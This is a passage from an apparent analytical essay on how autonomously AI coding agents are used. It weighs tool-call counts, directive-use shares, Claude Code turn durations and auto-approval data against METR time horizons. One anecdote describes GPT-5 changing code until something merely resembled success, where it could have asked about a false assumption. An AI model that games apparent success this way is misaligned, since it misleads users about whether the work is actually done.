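*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found much tighter limits elsewhere. It draws on a survey of 306 people who build agents and interviews with 20 teams. It kept the 86 survey answers about systems in production or pilot use, many of them in finance, technology and corporate services. Of the 60 respondents in this group who reported how many steps their agent takes before a human intervenes, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five.

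The 68% is based on 60 answers, so sampling error alone could put the true share anywhere from about 56% to 80%. The respondents also came largely from the researchers' professional networks and from events about agents, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating their figures as fixed estimates of prevalence. A step in the survey is also not necessarily a single tool call. The size of the gap between the survey's figures and Anthropic's is therefore uncertain, although both sources describe agents in the middle and second half of 2025.

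Weaker models do not seem to explain the limited number of steps. Ten of the 20 interviewed teams said they used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, among the strongest models at the time. The teams limited steps on purpose, because the problems were complex, the agent's plans varied from run to run, and long runs took time. Sixteen of the 20 used structured workflows. For example, one agent that handles insurance approvals always looks up the coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, and it works alone only within each stage. Just one team let its agent explore freely, and only in a sandbox, where mistakes can't cause damage outside it.

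In such a system, a better model doesn't lengthen the chain until someone changes the workflow. Some teams also kept old models running alongside new ones, because their prompts and tests depended on how the old model behaved and upgrading could break the agent. Pan and colleagues therefore have good evidence that exercised autonomy was low in 2025, but none on its growth, because they asked about the number of steps only once.

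### Why a tool-call count is a weak proxy

The number of tool calls a job takes depends on how the model works as well as on the size of the job. One model may open five files in five calls, while another reads all five with a single command. The first model makes five times as many consecutive calls but does no more work without supervision.

This effect can be large. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran seven models five times on each of the same 100 programming tasks. The median number of steps (responses from the model) ranged from 33 for GPT-6 Astra, which came second, to 166 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which came fourth. Claude Opus 5.5 came first, but it took about five times as many steps as Astra and scored only 3.6 points higher. Within each model, the number of steps had almost no correlation with the score.

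Models also differ in how they build software from scratch. In *ProgramBench* (2026), which asks models to rebuild existing programs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a median of 868 commands per task, while some other models wrote most of the code in effectively one step. If a company's staff switched between two such models, their average number of consecutive tool calls could change severalfold even if they delegated the same work.

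Better models can even make fewer consecutive tool calls. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a model given further training through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The model then solved tasks it had failed before, yet its median number of steps fell from 150 to 98 on one benchmark and from 102 to 78 on another. Measured by tool calls, its autonomy would have fallen by 35% and 24%. Anthropic's figures could therefore understate the growth in delegated work as easily as overstate it, depending on whether Claude Opus 4 took larger or smaller steps than earlier models.

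A long chain of tool calls can also mean that the agent is stuck. In the training data that *SWE-Master* (2026) draws on, success rates fall steadily as attempts take more turns, partly because harder tasks need more turns and partly because errors accumulate. Models also differ in when they stop to ask. A developer in the thread started by tdko reported that when a request rested on a false assumption, GPT-5 would keep changing the code until something resembled success, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally stopped and asked. This is one person's experience, but it shows how a model can make more consecutive tool calls by failing to ask a question that most users would want it to ask.

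Finally, the logs do not always show whether a person interrupted the chain. Programs such as Claude Code send the model automatic reminders and instructions in the same form as the user's messages. *TraceDance* (2026), which builds tests from records of real agent use, found that people had written only about three quarters of the messages in this form in its Claude Code sessions, and less than a third in its sessions with another agent, OpenClaw. Counting all of them as human input would make chains look shorter and inflate the number of human turns. Anthropic's study does not explain how it handled the automatic messages.

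### Later counts

Several researchers have since published tool-call counts from real sessions, but they all measure something slightly different from Anthropic's longest chain. The most detailed count is in *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), which covers about 4,300 Claude Code and Codex sessions collected from 43 developers between September 2025 and June 2026. Agents made an average of 10.8 tool calls per request, with a median of two, and one request in a hundred led to 113 or more. A larger pool from the same project, reported in SyFI TraceLab's *How much work does one coding session, and one request, contain?*, has a slightly lower average and a median of one.

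Other collections are broader but less detailed. *SWE-chat* (2026) covers open-source developers who chose to publish their agent sessions, and contains 229,000 prompts and two million tool calls. *87% Agent, 13% Human* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises a study of 13.5 million sessions with GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. The last three averages in the table are the number of tool calls divided by the number of messages people wrote.

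| Source | Average tool calls per human message | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 10.8 | 2 |
| SyFI TraceLab | 8.9 | 1 |
| *TraceDance* (Claude Code sessions) | 9.0 | not given |
| *SWE-chat* | 8.7 | not given |
| Vaughan (GitHub Copilot) | 7.1 | not given |

The averages are close together, and Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives a similar one for Claude Code's customers, about ten actions per prompt. They range from less than half to about half of the 21.2 that Anthropic measured among its staff in August 2025. This does not mean that its staff gave agents more freedom, because the 21.2 is based on the longest chains. These are normally well above the average, especially when most requests need one or two calls and a few need a hundred. Each source also pools many months into one figure, so none provides a second growth rate to compare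 with the 5.4-month doubling time.

The closest continuation of this data is Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, which again covers the company's staff. Its main measure was turn duration instead of tool calls, but it also reported that human interventions per internal session fell from 5.4 in August 2025 to 3.3 in December. That is a halving time of 5.6 months, compared with about ten months for the fall in human turns between February and August. The apparent acceleration may come from a change in what Anthropic counted, since the August value is 4.1 in the earlier series and 5.4 in the later one. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks also doubled, by Claude's own classification of the sessions, so at least inside the company, people were not interrupting less simply because they had stopped noticing failures.

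## January 2025 to 2026: directive use rises, then falls back

Anthropic's employees are unusual users, and the tool-call counts cover only their coding. The Anthropic Economic Index covers a much wider group, users of the Claude.ai website and app. The share of directive conversations, in which the user hands Claude a whole task, rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November, while the time horizon kept growing.

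### How the Index sorts conversations

A Claude model reads each sampled conversation and assigns it to one of five interaction types. Anthropic's staff see only the totals. The translation and email examples in the table come from Anthropic.

| Type | Group | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Hands over a task, with minimal back-and-forth | "Translate this document" |
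| Feedback loop | Automation | Hands over a task and gives feedback as needed | "Edit this email", then "make it more casual" |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | Works on a task together with Claude | Drafting a report section by section |
| Learning | Augmentation | Asks for information or an explanation | Asking how compound interest works |
| Validation | Augmentation | Asks for feedback on their own work | Asking whether an essay's argument holds up |

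Some of the types are hard to tell apart. Feedback loops and task iterations both take several rounds, and the model has to classify them by whether the user is correcting Claude's work or collaborating on it. No type fit 3.9% of conversations in August 2025 and 3.0% in November.

For the November figures, Anthropic randomly sampled one million conversations from 13 to 20 November on Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans, so the figures mostly represent consumer use. The next sample was the same size and covered 5 to 12 February 2026. Anthropic also samples a million records from its API. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, notes that the API is separate from the versions of Claude that Amazon and Google offer on their clouds.

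Each conversation counts once, whether it is a one-line question or an afternoon's work, so the directive share measures how often people hand over tasks but not how large those tasks are.

### The Claude.ai series

Anthropic labels its earliest sample January 2025, although some of its conversations date from December 2024. The table leaves out a sample from February and March 2025, as does Anthropic's main comparison.

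| Sample | Directive | Automation | Augmentation | Odds of directive use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 27% | 41% | 56% | 0.37 |
| August 2025 | 39% | 49% | 47% | 0.64 |
| November 2025 | 32% | 45% | 52% | 0.47 |
| February 2026 | about 32–33% (estimate) | 44% | 53% | about 0.48 |

These figures are accurate to about a percentage point. For example, Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) gives augmentation in January 2025 as 57%, not 56%.

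Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a summary of the Index report *Learning curves*, is the source for February's automation and augmentation shares. It gives the directive share only by length of use: 38.1% for newer users and 29.4% for people who had signed up at least six months earlier. Adding feedback loops gives automation shares of 49.8% and 41.5%. These shares exclude conversations that fit no type. Excluding those conversations from the overall automation share raises it from 44% to 45.4%, which is a little under halfway from the experienced users' figure to the newer users'. Newer users therefore held a little under half of the conversations, which puts the overall directive share at 32% or 33%, about the same as in November.

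Feedback loops, the part of automation that isn't directive use, made up about 14% of conversations in January 2025, 10% in August and 13% in November. Directive use gained 12 percentage points by August but automation gained only eight, so roughly a third of the rise in directive use came from conversations that would already have counted as automation. Users may have needed to make fewer corrections, or the model classifying the conversations may have drawn the line between directive use and feedback loops differently.

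The series effectively ends in February 2026. In June, Anthropic replaced the one-week samples with continuous sampling and began to pool chat with Cowork, its agent for work outside programming. The five types stayed the same, and automation still means directive use plus feedback loops. But people probably hand over tasks more often in Cowork than in chat, so a higher directive share in the pooled data could come entirely from Cowork's growth. Anthropic also links automation shares to survey answers from about 9,700 people, but it calculates those shares differently, using up to 20 sessions per person across chat, Cowork and Claude Code. As of mid-November 2026, Anthropic listed the Index as last updated on 26 June.

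The new sampling shows how unrepresentative a single week can be. Personal use rises from around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and tax questions were eight times as common in mid-April as on an average day in May. The November and February samples each include a weekend, but neither is long enough to average out seasonal changes.

### The odds against the time horizon

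The odds of directive use rose from 0.27/0.73 = 0.37 in January 2025 to 0.39/0.61 = 0.64 in August, an increase of 1.7 times. They then fell to 0.32/0.68 = 0.47 in November, only 1.3 times the January value. The doubling time was about nine months from January to August, but 29 months from January to November. From August to November, the odds had a halving time of just under seven months.

The next table compares these factors with the growth of the time horizon over the same periods, using METR's original doubling time of seven months and the 131 days it later measured for models released since 2023.

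| Period | Odds of directive use | Horizon, doubling every 7 months | Horizon, doubling every 131 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to August 2025 | × 1.7 | × 2.0 | × 3.1 |
| January to November 2025 | × 1.3 | × 2.7 | × 5.0 |
| January 2025 to February 2026 | × 1.3 | × 3.6 | × 8.1 |

Up to August 2025, directive use nearly kept up with the original trend. Six months later, it was far behind both trends.

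The odds and the horizon have different units, so the size of the gap between them means little. It also depends on the assumed ceiling on directive use. If that ceiling is 60% of conversations, the odds measured against it rise to 2.3 times their January value by August, faster than the seven-month trend, and stand at 1.4 times that value in November. A lower ceiling can therefore make the rise look as fast as the benchmark's, but directive use still falls after August, while the horizon did not fall.

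Comparing models from the same company gives a similar result. Claude Opus 4.5, released just after the November sample, had a time horizon about three times that of Claude Opus 4, which was available in August. By February, paid Claude.ai users were choosing an Opus model for 51% of their usage, so many of them were using the stronger model. The directive share was still about the same as in November.

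### How Anthropic interpreted the rise and the fall

Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) presented the August figure in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* under the heading "Directive automation is accelerating" and summarised it as "Users are entrusting Claude with more autonomy". This was the first edition of the report in which automation exceeded augmentation. They also found that tasks involving new code had grown from 4.1% to 8.6% of conversations, while debugging had fallen from 16.1% to 13.3%. They took this as a sign that people might be getting what they wanted in a single exchange.

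Appel and colleagues offered several explanations without choosing between them. Better models may produce a good answer on the first attempt, so users need fewer follow-ups. Users may have grown more confident handing over whole tasks. The user base may also have changed. A different mix of tasks did not seem to explain the rise, since directive use rose across a wide range of occupational categories.

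In its January 2026 report, *Economic primitives*, Anthropic concluded that the August spike had overstated how quickly people were moving towards automation. It still saw an underlying trend in that direction, because automation in November was four points higher than in January 2025.

Anthropic suggested that new product features might have encouraged more collaborative use. Between the two samples, Claude.ai gained file creation, memory that lasts across conversations, and Skills, which let users customise workflows. The explanation is plausible because someone who gets a finished spreadsheet from Claude has something concrete to revise. But Anthropic did not test it, and the same features also make it easier to hand over a whole job.

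Use also shifted somewhat towards softer skills, with more design, management and education. That can't be the main cause of the return to augmentation, which happened across many occupational groups. The school calendar doesn't explain it well either. August falls in the summer holidays of many countries and November in term time, so a calendar effect should have shown up mostly as more learning conversations, but the growth came mainly from task iteration.

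Changes in the model used to classify conversations may also explain part of the rise and fall. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 for the August conversations and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for November. Appel and colleagues measured the effect of an earlier change by reclassifying the August conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the classifier for the spring sample. This put automation at 45% instead of 49%, but directive use still rose significantly.

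Four points equals the whole fall in automation between August and November, half the rise from January to August, and the January-to-November increase on which Anthropic based its claim of an underlying trend. If the older model's figure for August is the better one, automation rose from 41% to 45% and then stayed there. The directive share moved more, rising 12 points and then falling seven, so differences in how the models sorted conversations are less likely to explain all of that movement. Re-sorting the August conversations with Sonnet 4.5 would show how much of the fall was real.

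### Newer and more experienced users

*Learning curves* found that users with at least six months' experience of Claude were 8.7 points less likely than newer ones to have a directive conversation, and more likely to iterate on a task or ask for explanations. In September 2025, directive use had seemed to be a sign of growing trust, which would mean that people delegate more the longer they use Claude. Anthropic wrote that the new finding pushes back against its own earlier hypothesis that automated use is more typical of experienced, sophisticated users.

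Claude also judged more of the experienced group's conversations successful, 73.1% compared with 66.7% for newer users. The difference shrank to about three percentage points when comparing people within the same narrowly defined task, and was about four after adding controls for model, type of use and country. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* concludes that getting good results from AI is a skill that improves with practice. Anthropic is more cautious, because early adopters may always have been more technical, and people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude and dropped out of the data.

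Whichever explanation is right, a low directive share doesn't mean that users distrust the model. A newcomer's one-off request for a haiku counts as directive. An hour spent revising a manuscript with Claude, one of the tasks with the most experienced users, will probably count as collaborative, even though Claude may do far more work.

A changing user base could have caused only a little of the fall. If the gap between the groups was the same size in 2025, a ten-point change in newer users' share of conversations would move the overall directive share by 0.9 points, so a seven-point fall would need a change of about 80 points. Rapid growth in users would also have pushed the directive share up, since newcomers are more directive.

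The February sample supports this. Signups were increasing, and the sample overlapped with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertising, which brought in many first-time users. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations and coursework fell from 19% to 12%, but the balance between automation and augmentation moved by only one point.

### Why API traffic is more directive, and what happens when coding moves there

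Directive use is much more common when companies' software calls Claude through the API than in chat. Appel and colleagues classed 77% of API traffic as automation in August 2025, and Anthropic found about three quarters in November. In the November sample, which covers a single week, 64% of API records were directive, against 32% of chat conversations. The odds of directive use were therefore nearly four times as high in the API as in chat (1.78 against 0.47), a difference far larger than any change within chat during the year.

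Much of this gap arises because programs send many of the requests. A program that sorts incoming emails or processes invoices sends Claude a fixed instruction and uses the answer, with nobody there to discuss it. Some of the gap, however, comes from how the data is recorded. Anthropic can't join API requests into sessions, so the Index classifies one prompt and one response at a time, sometimes from the middle of a longer session. A single exchange has no room for back-and-forth, so it is more likely to be classified as directive.

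Coding has been moving from chat to the API, largely because people now do it in Claude Code, whose requests make up a large part of the API sample. This can lower the directive share in chat without anyone delegating less. If 39 of 100 chat conversations are directive, and ten of those are bug-fix requests that move to Claude Code, then 29 of the remaining 90 are directive, or 32%. That drop is as large as the entire fall from August to November, yet the ten people are still delegating the same work, probably giving Claude more autonomy than before.

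The actual effect was probably smaller. Computing tasks fell from about 37% of chat conversations in August to 34% in November. For departures alone to cause that drop, between four and five of every 100 conversations would have had to leave. Even if all of them were directive, the directive share would have fallen to about 36%, which accounts for roughly three of the seven points. This estimate assumes nothing else changed, but new users bringing other kinds of conversation would also reduce computing's share. Since the return to collaboration was broad, the migration of coding can explain only part of it.

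The size of the migration is also uncertain. In *Learning curves*, Anthropic reports that computing's share of tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai between August 2025 and February 2026 and rose by 14% in the API, but it also puts computing at 35% of chat conversations in February, only slightly below the August figure. Business Data Solutions points out that the February report uses a newer version of the occupational codes than earlier reports did, which makes comparisons of task shares less reliable.

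The same migration makes the API figures harder to interpret. *Learning curves* found that automation in the API fell sharply between November and February, just as more agentic coding arrived there. Yet Anthropic describes coding as moving from augmentative use in chat to more automated workflows in the API. The likely reason for the contradiction is that Claude Code breaks a job into many small requests, which the Index labels separately. A request from the middle of a job includes the results of earlier steps, so it may look like a collaboration even if no person has written anything for half an hour. PPC Land also attributes the fall to how workflows are classified. If this is right, an agent working alone for longer could lower the measured automation share.

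### Automation and autonomy

Since January 2026 the Index has measured autonomy separately from automation. Automation describes the form of the interaction, and autonomy describes how much of the decision-making the user leaves to Claude. Anthropic's example of translating a paragraph into French is highly automated but involves little autonomy, because the original text determines nearly all of the output. Building a website through ten rounds of comments would count as augmentation but involve a lot of autonomy, because Claude would choose the layout, the code and much of the wording.

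A Claude model rates autonomy from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). In the June 2026 edition, calculations, translations and question-and-answer exchanges had the lowest ratings, while apps, games and presentations had some of the highest.

Directive share and average autonomy ratings often differ. In November 2025, API traffic was twice as directive as chat, but Claude.ai users gave the model more autonomy on average. They also brought larger tasks, which would have taken a person working alone an estimated 3.1 hours, compared with 1.7 hours for API tasks. In February 2026, newer users had a directive share almost a third higher than experienced users, but the two groups' average autonomy ratings were nearly identical, at 3.42 and 3.40.

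The autonomy rating is no better for measuring growth. It rose from 3.38 in November to 3.41 in February. That difference is statistically significant because the samples are so large, but it is tiny on a five-point scale. The rating also has no doubling time, since nobody knows how much more independence a 4 represents than a 3. It is also coarse, with software development and help with everyday personal tasks both averaging about 3.5, even though a person would have needed an estimated 3.3 hours for the software requests and 1.8 for the personal ones. Anthropic checked its new measures against a human researcher's ratings on a small set of conversations, and claims only that they are directionally accurate.

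Directive use measures only one part of exercised autonomy, whether the user steps in. The series is useful evidence that chat users handed over whole tasks only slightly more often in February 2026 than a year earlier, despite much stronger models. It doesn't measure how long Claude worked or how many decisions it made, so a two-second translation counts as much as a finished application. It also misses work that has moved to products built for delegation, such as Claude Code, where Anthropic found in June 2026 that Claude had more autonomy than in chat for most kinds of output. Autonomy could therefore have grown rapidly among people who use agents while the directive share in chat barely changed.

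## October 2025 to February 2026: the longest Claude Code turns double while the median stays at 45 seconds

The directive share doesn't measure how long Claude worked, but in February 2026 Anthropic published turn durations from Claude Code's logs. The longest turns nearly doubled in length in a little over three months, about as fast as the time horizon was growing, while the median turn did not get longer.

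### How Anthropic measured turn duration

Anthropic's turn durations cover all interactive use of Claude Code but exclude runs that a script starts with nobody present, which may be the most autonomous. A turn ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Anthropic does not list permission requests among these endings. If a turn's duration includes the time Claude waits for someone to approve a command, some long turns are partly waiting time.

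The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. The 99.9th percentile, measured as a seven-day rolling average, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It declined somewhat from mid-January, and Anthropic put it at about 42 minutes when it published the study on 18 February.

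Anthropic calls turn duration an imperfect proxy for autonomy, because the logs show only the combined effect of changes in the agents' speed and in their tasks. If agents worked 20% faster in January than in September, the work done in a 99.9th-percentile turn grew by a factor of 1.8 × 1.2 ≈ 2.2, while the turn's duration grew by a factor of 1.8.

### The growth rate depends on the end date

From late September to early January is about 3.3 months, and from late September to mid-February about 4.6. Taking the starting value as 25 minutes, the doubling times are

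T (to early January) = 3.3 × 0.693 / ln(45/25) ≈ 3.9 months

T (to mid-February) = 4.6 × 0.693 / ln(42/25) ≈ 6.1 months

Adding six more weeks of data, over which the longest turns shortened by three minutes, raises the estimated doubling time from about four months to about six. The starting and ending values are also approximate. If "under 25" means 24 minutes and "over 45" means 46, the four-month estimate becomes 3.5 months.

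The table compares this growth with three of METR's estimates for the time horizon.

| Quantity | Growth to early January | Growth to mid-February |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9th percentile turn | × 1.8 | × 1.7 |
| Median turn | no trend | no trend |
| Horizon, doubling every 7 months | × 1.4 | × 1.6 |
| Horizon, doubling every 131 days | × 1.7 | × 2.1 |
| Horizon, doubling every 89 days | × 2.2 | × 3.0 |

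In early January the longest turns kept pace with the 131-day trend. By mid-February they had fallen behind it but were still slightly ahead of the original seven-month trend.

Anthropic suggests two reasons for the decline. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, which changed the mix of sessions. People also came back from the holidays and may have moved from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. If holiday projects lengthened the longest turns, early January was a seasonal high, and the four-month doubling time is too short.

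### Turn durations outside Anthropic

Jellyfish Research has turn durations from other companies that use Claude Code. Jellyfish sells software for measuring engineering work, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The open-source sessions in *SWE-chat* provide a second check that involves no vendor.

| Source | Period | Median turn | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | mid-February 2026 | about 45 s | about 42 min |
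| Jellyfish Research | spring 2026 | 1 min | 94 min |
| *SWE-chat* (Claude Code only) | January to September 2026 | about 20 s | 55 min |

In all three sources, most turns are short and a few last much longer. In *SWE-chat*, 90% of turns took less than a minute and a half. Among Jellyfish's customers, 5% of turns lasted at least eight minutes and 1% lasted at least 27 minutes.

The differences between the rows are not evidence of growth. An increase from 42 minutes in February to 94 in the spring would imply a doubling time of under two months, but Jellyfish counts time differently from Anthropic. It takes the minutes between the start and end of a turn, adds one, and includes gaps in which the agent was idle. Because of the added minute, its method can't produce a duration shorter than one minute, so its median is compatible with Anthropic's 45 seconds.

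The idle gaps have a larger effect on the longest turns. In a small sample of these, Jellyfish found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process, and another that only ran a scheduled check every ten minutes. Jellyfish also concluded that long-running agents are more productive, because the longest 0.1% of turns produced about 20 times as many commits (saved sets of code changes) as turns below the 90th percentile. But the longest turns lasted at least 94 minutes, while the median turn lasted one minute, so their output per minute was probably lower.

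*SWE-chat* has its own bias, since about 16% of its sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool. Its median was also fairly stable over the nine months, while its 99.9th percentile fluctuated without a clear trend.

### Auto-approval and interruptions

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users can let it act without asking, which Anthropic calls auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

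People who trust the agent more also interrupt it more. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each step before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt later, while experienced users let Claude run and intervene when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also have harder tasks, which need more input. Not every interruption is a correction. In 32% of interruptions the person supplied missing technical context or corrected Claude, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7% the person had already received enough help to continue alone.

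Learned trust probably doesn't explain all of the increase in auto-approval. Some people may be changing a default setting they dislike. The data also include only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to auto-approve from the start. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would separate learned trust from this selection effect.

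In *SWE-chat*, whose users are early adopters, people interrupted 4.5% of Claude Code turns, close to Anthropic's figure for beginners, and the rate hardly changed from January to September. Anthropic found that Claude paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But in *SWE-chat*, Claude asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted. Users there corrected the agent or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, so the low interruption rate does not mean they were satisfied.

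Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls from its public API, where it can't measure turns. Claude classified 73% of the calls as having some human involvement. The share was 87% on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. These shares are upper limits, because in Anthropic's manual checks, Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

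The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that nearly half of the calls were for software engineering and that no other field accounted for more than a few percent. All of the evidence on turn duration is therefore about programming.

### One turn in a thousand

Several Hacker News commenters objected to the focus on the 99.9th percentile in Anthropic's study. One, dmbche, accused the company of cherry-picking, saying it had not shown that turn duration is a proxy for autonomy and had used only the longest 0.1% of turns over a short period. Another, louiereederson, found the result more suspect because the lower percentiles showed no clear trend, and suggested showing the percentiles separately for each cohort of users.

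The objection is strong if the question is how autonomously people normally use agents. A developer who sends 40 prompts each working day would have one turn of this length every five weeks, if such turns were spread evenly among users. They probably aren't, and many users have probably never had one. The study's heading for this result, "Claude Code is working autonomously for longer", is true of only a small fraction of turns.

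Anthropic's answer is that a flat median is what one would expect from a fast-growing product, because newcomers are less experienced and give Claude less latitude. Its own auto-approval figures can show how this works. Suppose newcomers auto-approve 20% of their sessions and veterans 40%, each group makes up half of the users, and everyone runs the same number of sessions. The average is

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 40% = 30%

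Then the number of users doubles, and everyone who joins is a newcomer. Veterans fall from half of the users to a quarter, and the average becomes

0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 40% = 25%

The average has fallen by a sixth, although no user has changed their behaviour. With interruption rates of 5% and 9%, the same influx would lower the average rate from 7% to 6%. If a company published only these averages, users would appear to be becoming both more cautious and less likely to intervene.

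The example resembles early 2026, when the number of Claude Code users doubled in about six weeks. The growth extended beyond Anthropic's product. Anthropic reported in a later study of Claude Code that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

Newcomers lower the 99.9th percentile of turn length as well as the median. If they double the number of turns and never have a long one, the new 99.9th percentile is the old 99.8th. Jellyfish's telemetry gives a rough idea of the difference between those two percentiles. Its 99th percentile is 27 minutes and its 99.9th is 94, so turn length rises about 3.5-fold as turns become ten times rarer. At that rate, the 99.8th percentile is about 31% below the 99.9th, and such an influx would have cut the longest turns from 45 minutes to 31, but they fell only to 42.

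So either many newcomers also had long turns, or existing users' turns kept getting longer. In the second case, existing users would have reached about 61 minutes by mid-February, and their doubling time since September would be 3.6 months instead of 6.1. This is an extreme case, since some newcomers surely ran long tasks and most of them probably sent fewer prompts than established users. But the possibility makes the decline after mid-January weak evidence that autonomy stopped growing.

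Newcomers are a less convincing explanation for the flat median. Another Hacker News user, bpodgursky, pointed out that most requests are quick questions and tiny bug fixes, whose size limits how long they take, whatever the model can do. The median would then stay flat even if nobody new joined. The data can't rule out either explanation. The most direct test would be to track percentiles for a fixed group of users, as louiereederson proposed.

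### The argument for a deployment overhang

Anthropic uses the longest turns as evidence of a deployment overhang, or unused capacity for independent work. The length of these turns rose smoothly across model releases, but it should have jumped with each new model if capability alone determined how long Claude worked. Anthropic therefore thinks other causes contributed, such as experienced users gaining trust, people attempting more ambitious tasks and improvements to Claude Code itself.

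The smooth rise in the longest turns is fairly good evidence that model capability wasn't the only cause. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November with a time horizon about three times that of Claude Opus 4, so capability alone would probably have produced a jump. The seven-day average can't have hidden a jump, because it would only have spread it over a week.

After the period of steady growth, the trend became less smooth. Latent Space's *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study* describes a rebound that coincided with the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February. Jellyfish Research, which separated turns by model, found that the 99.9th percentile turn stayed around 70 to 100 minutes for Opus 4.6. For Opus 4.7, the next release, it started lower, rose sharply to above 150 minutes during early adoption and settled near 90 by late April.

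Jellyfish thinks that users explore each new model and extend their trust until they reach a stable range. But a model's first users are rarely typical, and the 99.9th percentile is noisy when there are few turns. Opus 4.7 settled in the same range as Opus 4.6, so the data show a temporary spike but no lasting gain from the newer model.

The inference from smooth growth to unused capability is weaker. One of Anthropic's three explanations is that the product improved. If a better harness made longer runs possible in December, users could not have had those runs in September, so there was no unused capability for them to discover. Longer turns also don't show that the work was good enough to keep.

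Anthropic's second piece of evidence for an overhang is that its staff intervened less often between August and December, while Claude Code succeeded more often on their hardest tasks. But autonomy may just be following capability here. An overhang would be easier to see if success had risen and interventions had stayed the same.

A more basic limitation of usage logs is that they mostly contain tasks people expected the AI to complete, as METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) notes from 5,305 Claude Code transcripts of seven METR technical staff. The logs therefore leave out the tasks people keep for themselves, which are the ones that would show whether there is an overhang.

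Developers may also have good reasons for short runs. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, the top challenge in developing agents was reliability, meaning consistently correct behaviour over time. If an agent can finish a five-hour task only half the time, its owner may sensibly choose not to give it tasks that long. Whether this unused capacity counts as an overhang depends on the required success rate, which Anthropic does not specify.

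If Anthropic is right that users were catching up with what the models could already do, the overhang should shrink between releases and widen again with each new model. Steady growth in the longest turns would then suggest that the overhang was shrinking for some users.

### Forty-two minutes and five hours

Anthropic compares its 42-minute figure with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of nearly five hours, but warns that the two are not directly comparable. METR measures how long tasks take humans, not how long the model runs, and its tests involve no human interaction or real consequences. In Claude Code, the agent asks questions and people interrupt it. Anthropic writes in a footnote, "We do not attempt to reason across these metrics", yet it goes on to suggest that together they show models get less latitude in practice than they can handle.

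The warning is justified. Jellyfish Research took METR's doubling trend to mean that agents would be able to run for up to four hours on a single task by the end of 2026, a reading METR explicitly rejects.

Comparing the two requires a factor that converts clock time into human time. METR's transcripts give a very rough range of about 1.5 to 13, based on the estimated time savings for its seven staff. The next table applies both ends of that range to Anthropic's turns, along with a factor of seven, which converts the 42 minutes into almost five hours of human time.

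| Human minutes per clock minute | Median turn (45 s) | 99.9th percentile turn (42 min) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | about 1 min | about 1 h |
| 7 | about 5 min | 4.9 h |
| 13 | about 10 min | 9.1 h |

The range is too wide to tell whether the longest turns fall short of Opus 4.5's horizon. Its upper end is probably too high for a single agent, because METR divided the estimated human time by the time people spent interacting with Claude, and the person with the largest time savings ran more than two main agents at once on average. METR also relied on a model's estimates of how long the work would take a human, which were typically within a factor of two or three of people's own estimates. If a human would take about four times as long as the agent, a 42-minute turn contains up to 2.8 hours of human work, or less if the agent spent part of it waiting.

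That is below the 50% horizon but well above the length at which Opus 4.5 would be reliable. In METR's 2025 paper, the 80% horizon was a sixth to a quarter of the 50% horizon, which would be 50 to 75 minutes for a five-hour model. At a factor of four, the longest turns would therefore be long enough that the model fails more than one in five tasks of that length on METR's suite. These users may have chosen tasks that suit the agent, but they don't appear to be leaving much reliable capability unused.

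The median turn is far shorter than the time horizon at any plausible conversion factor. This gap is weaker evidence of an overhang than it seems, because many requests can't be turned into longer tasks. For example, a more capable agent would not spend five hours explaining what a function does.

Opus 4.6 makes a gap at the upper end more likely. Its horizon is about 12 hours, so a 42-minute turn would match it only at a factor of 17, which is above METR's range. With METR's noise-corrected estimate of about 7.6 hours, the factor would be 11, near the top of the range. But the model had been out for only a couple of weeks when Anthropic published its study, so users had little time to try longer tasks with it.

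## December 2025 to June 2026: users delegate larger tasks

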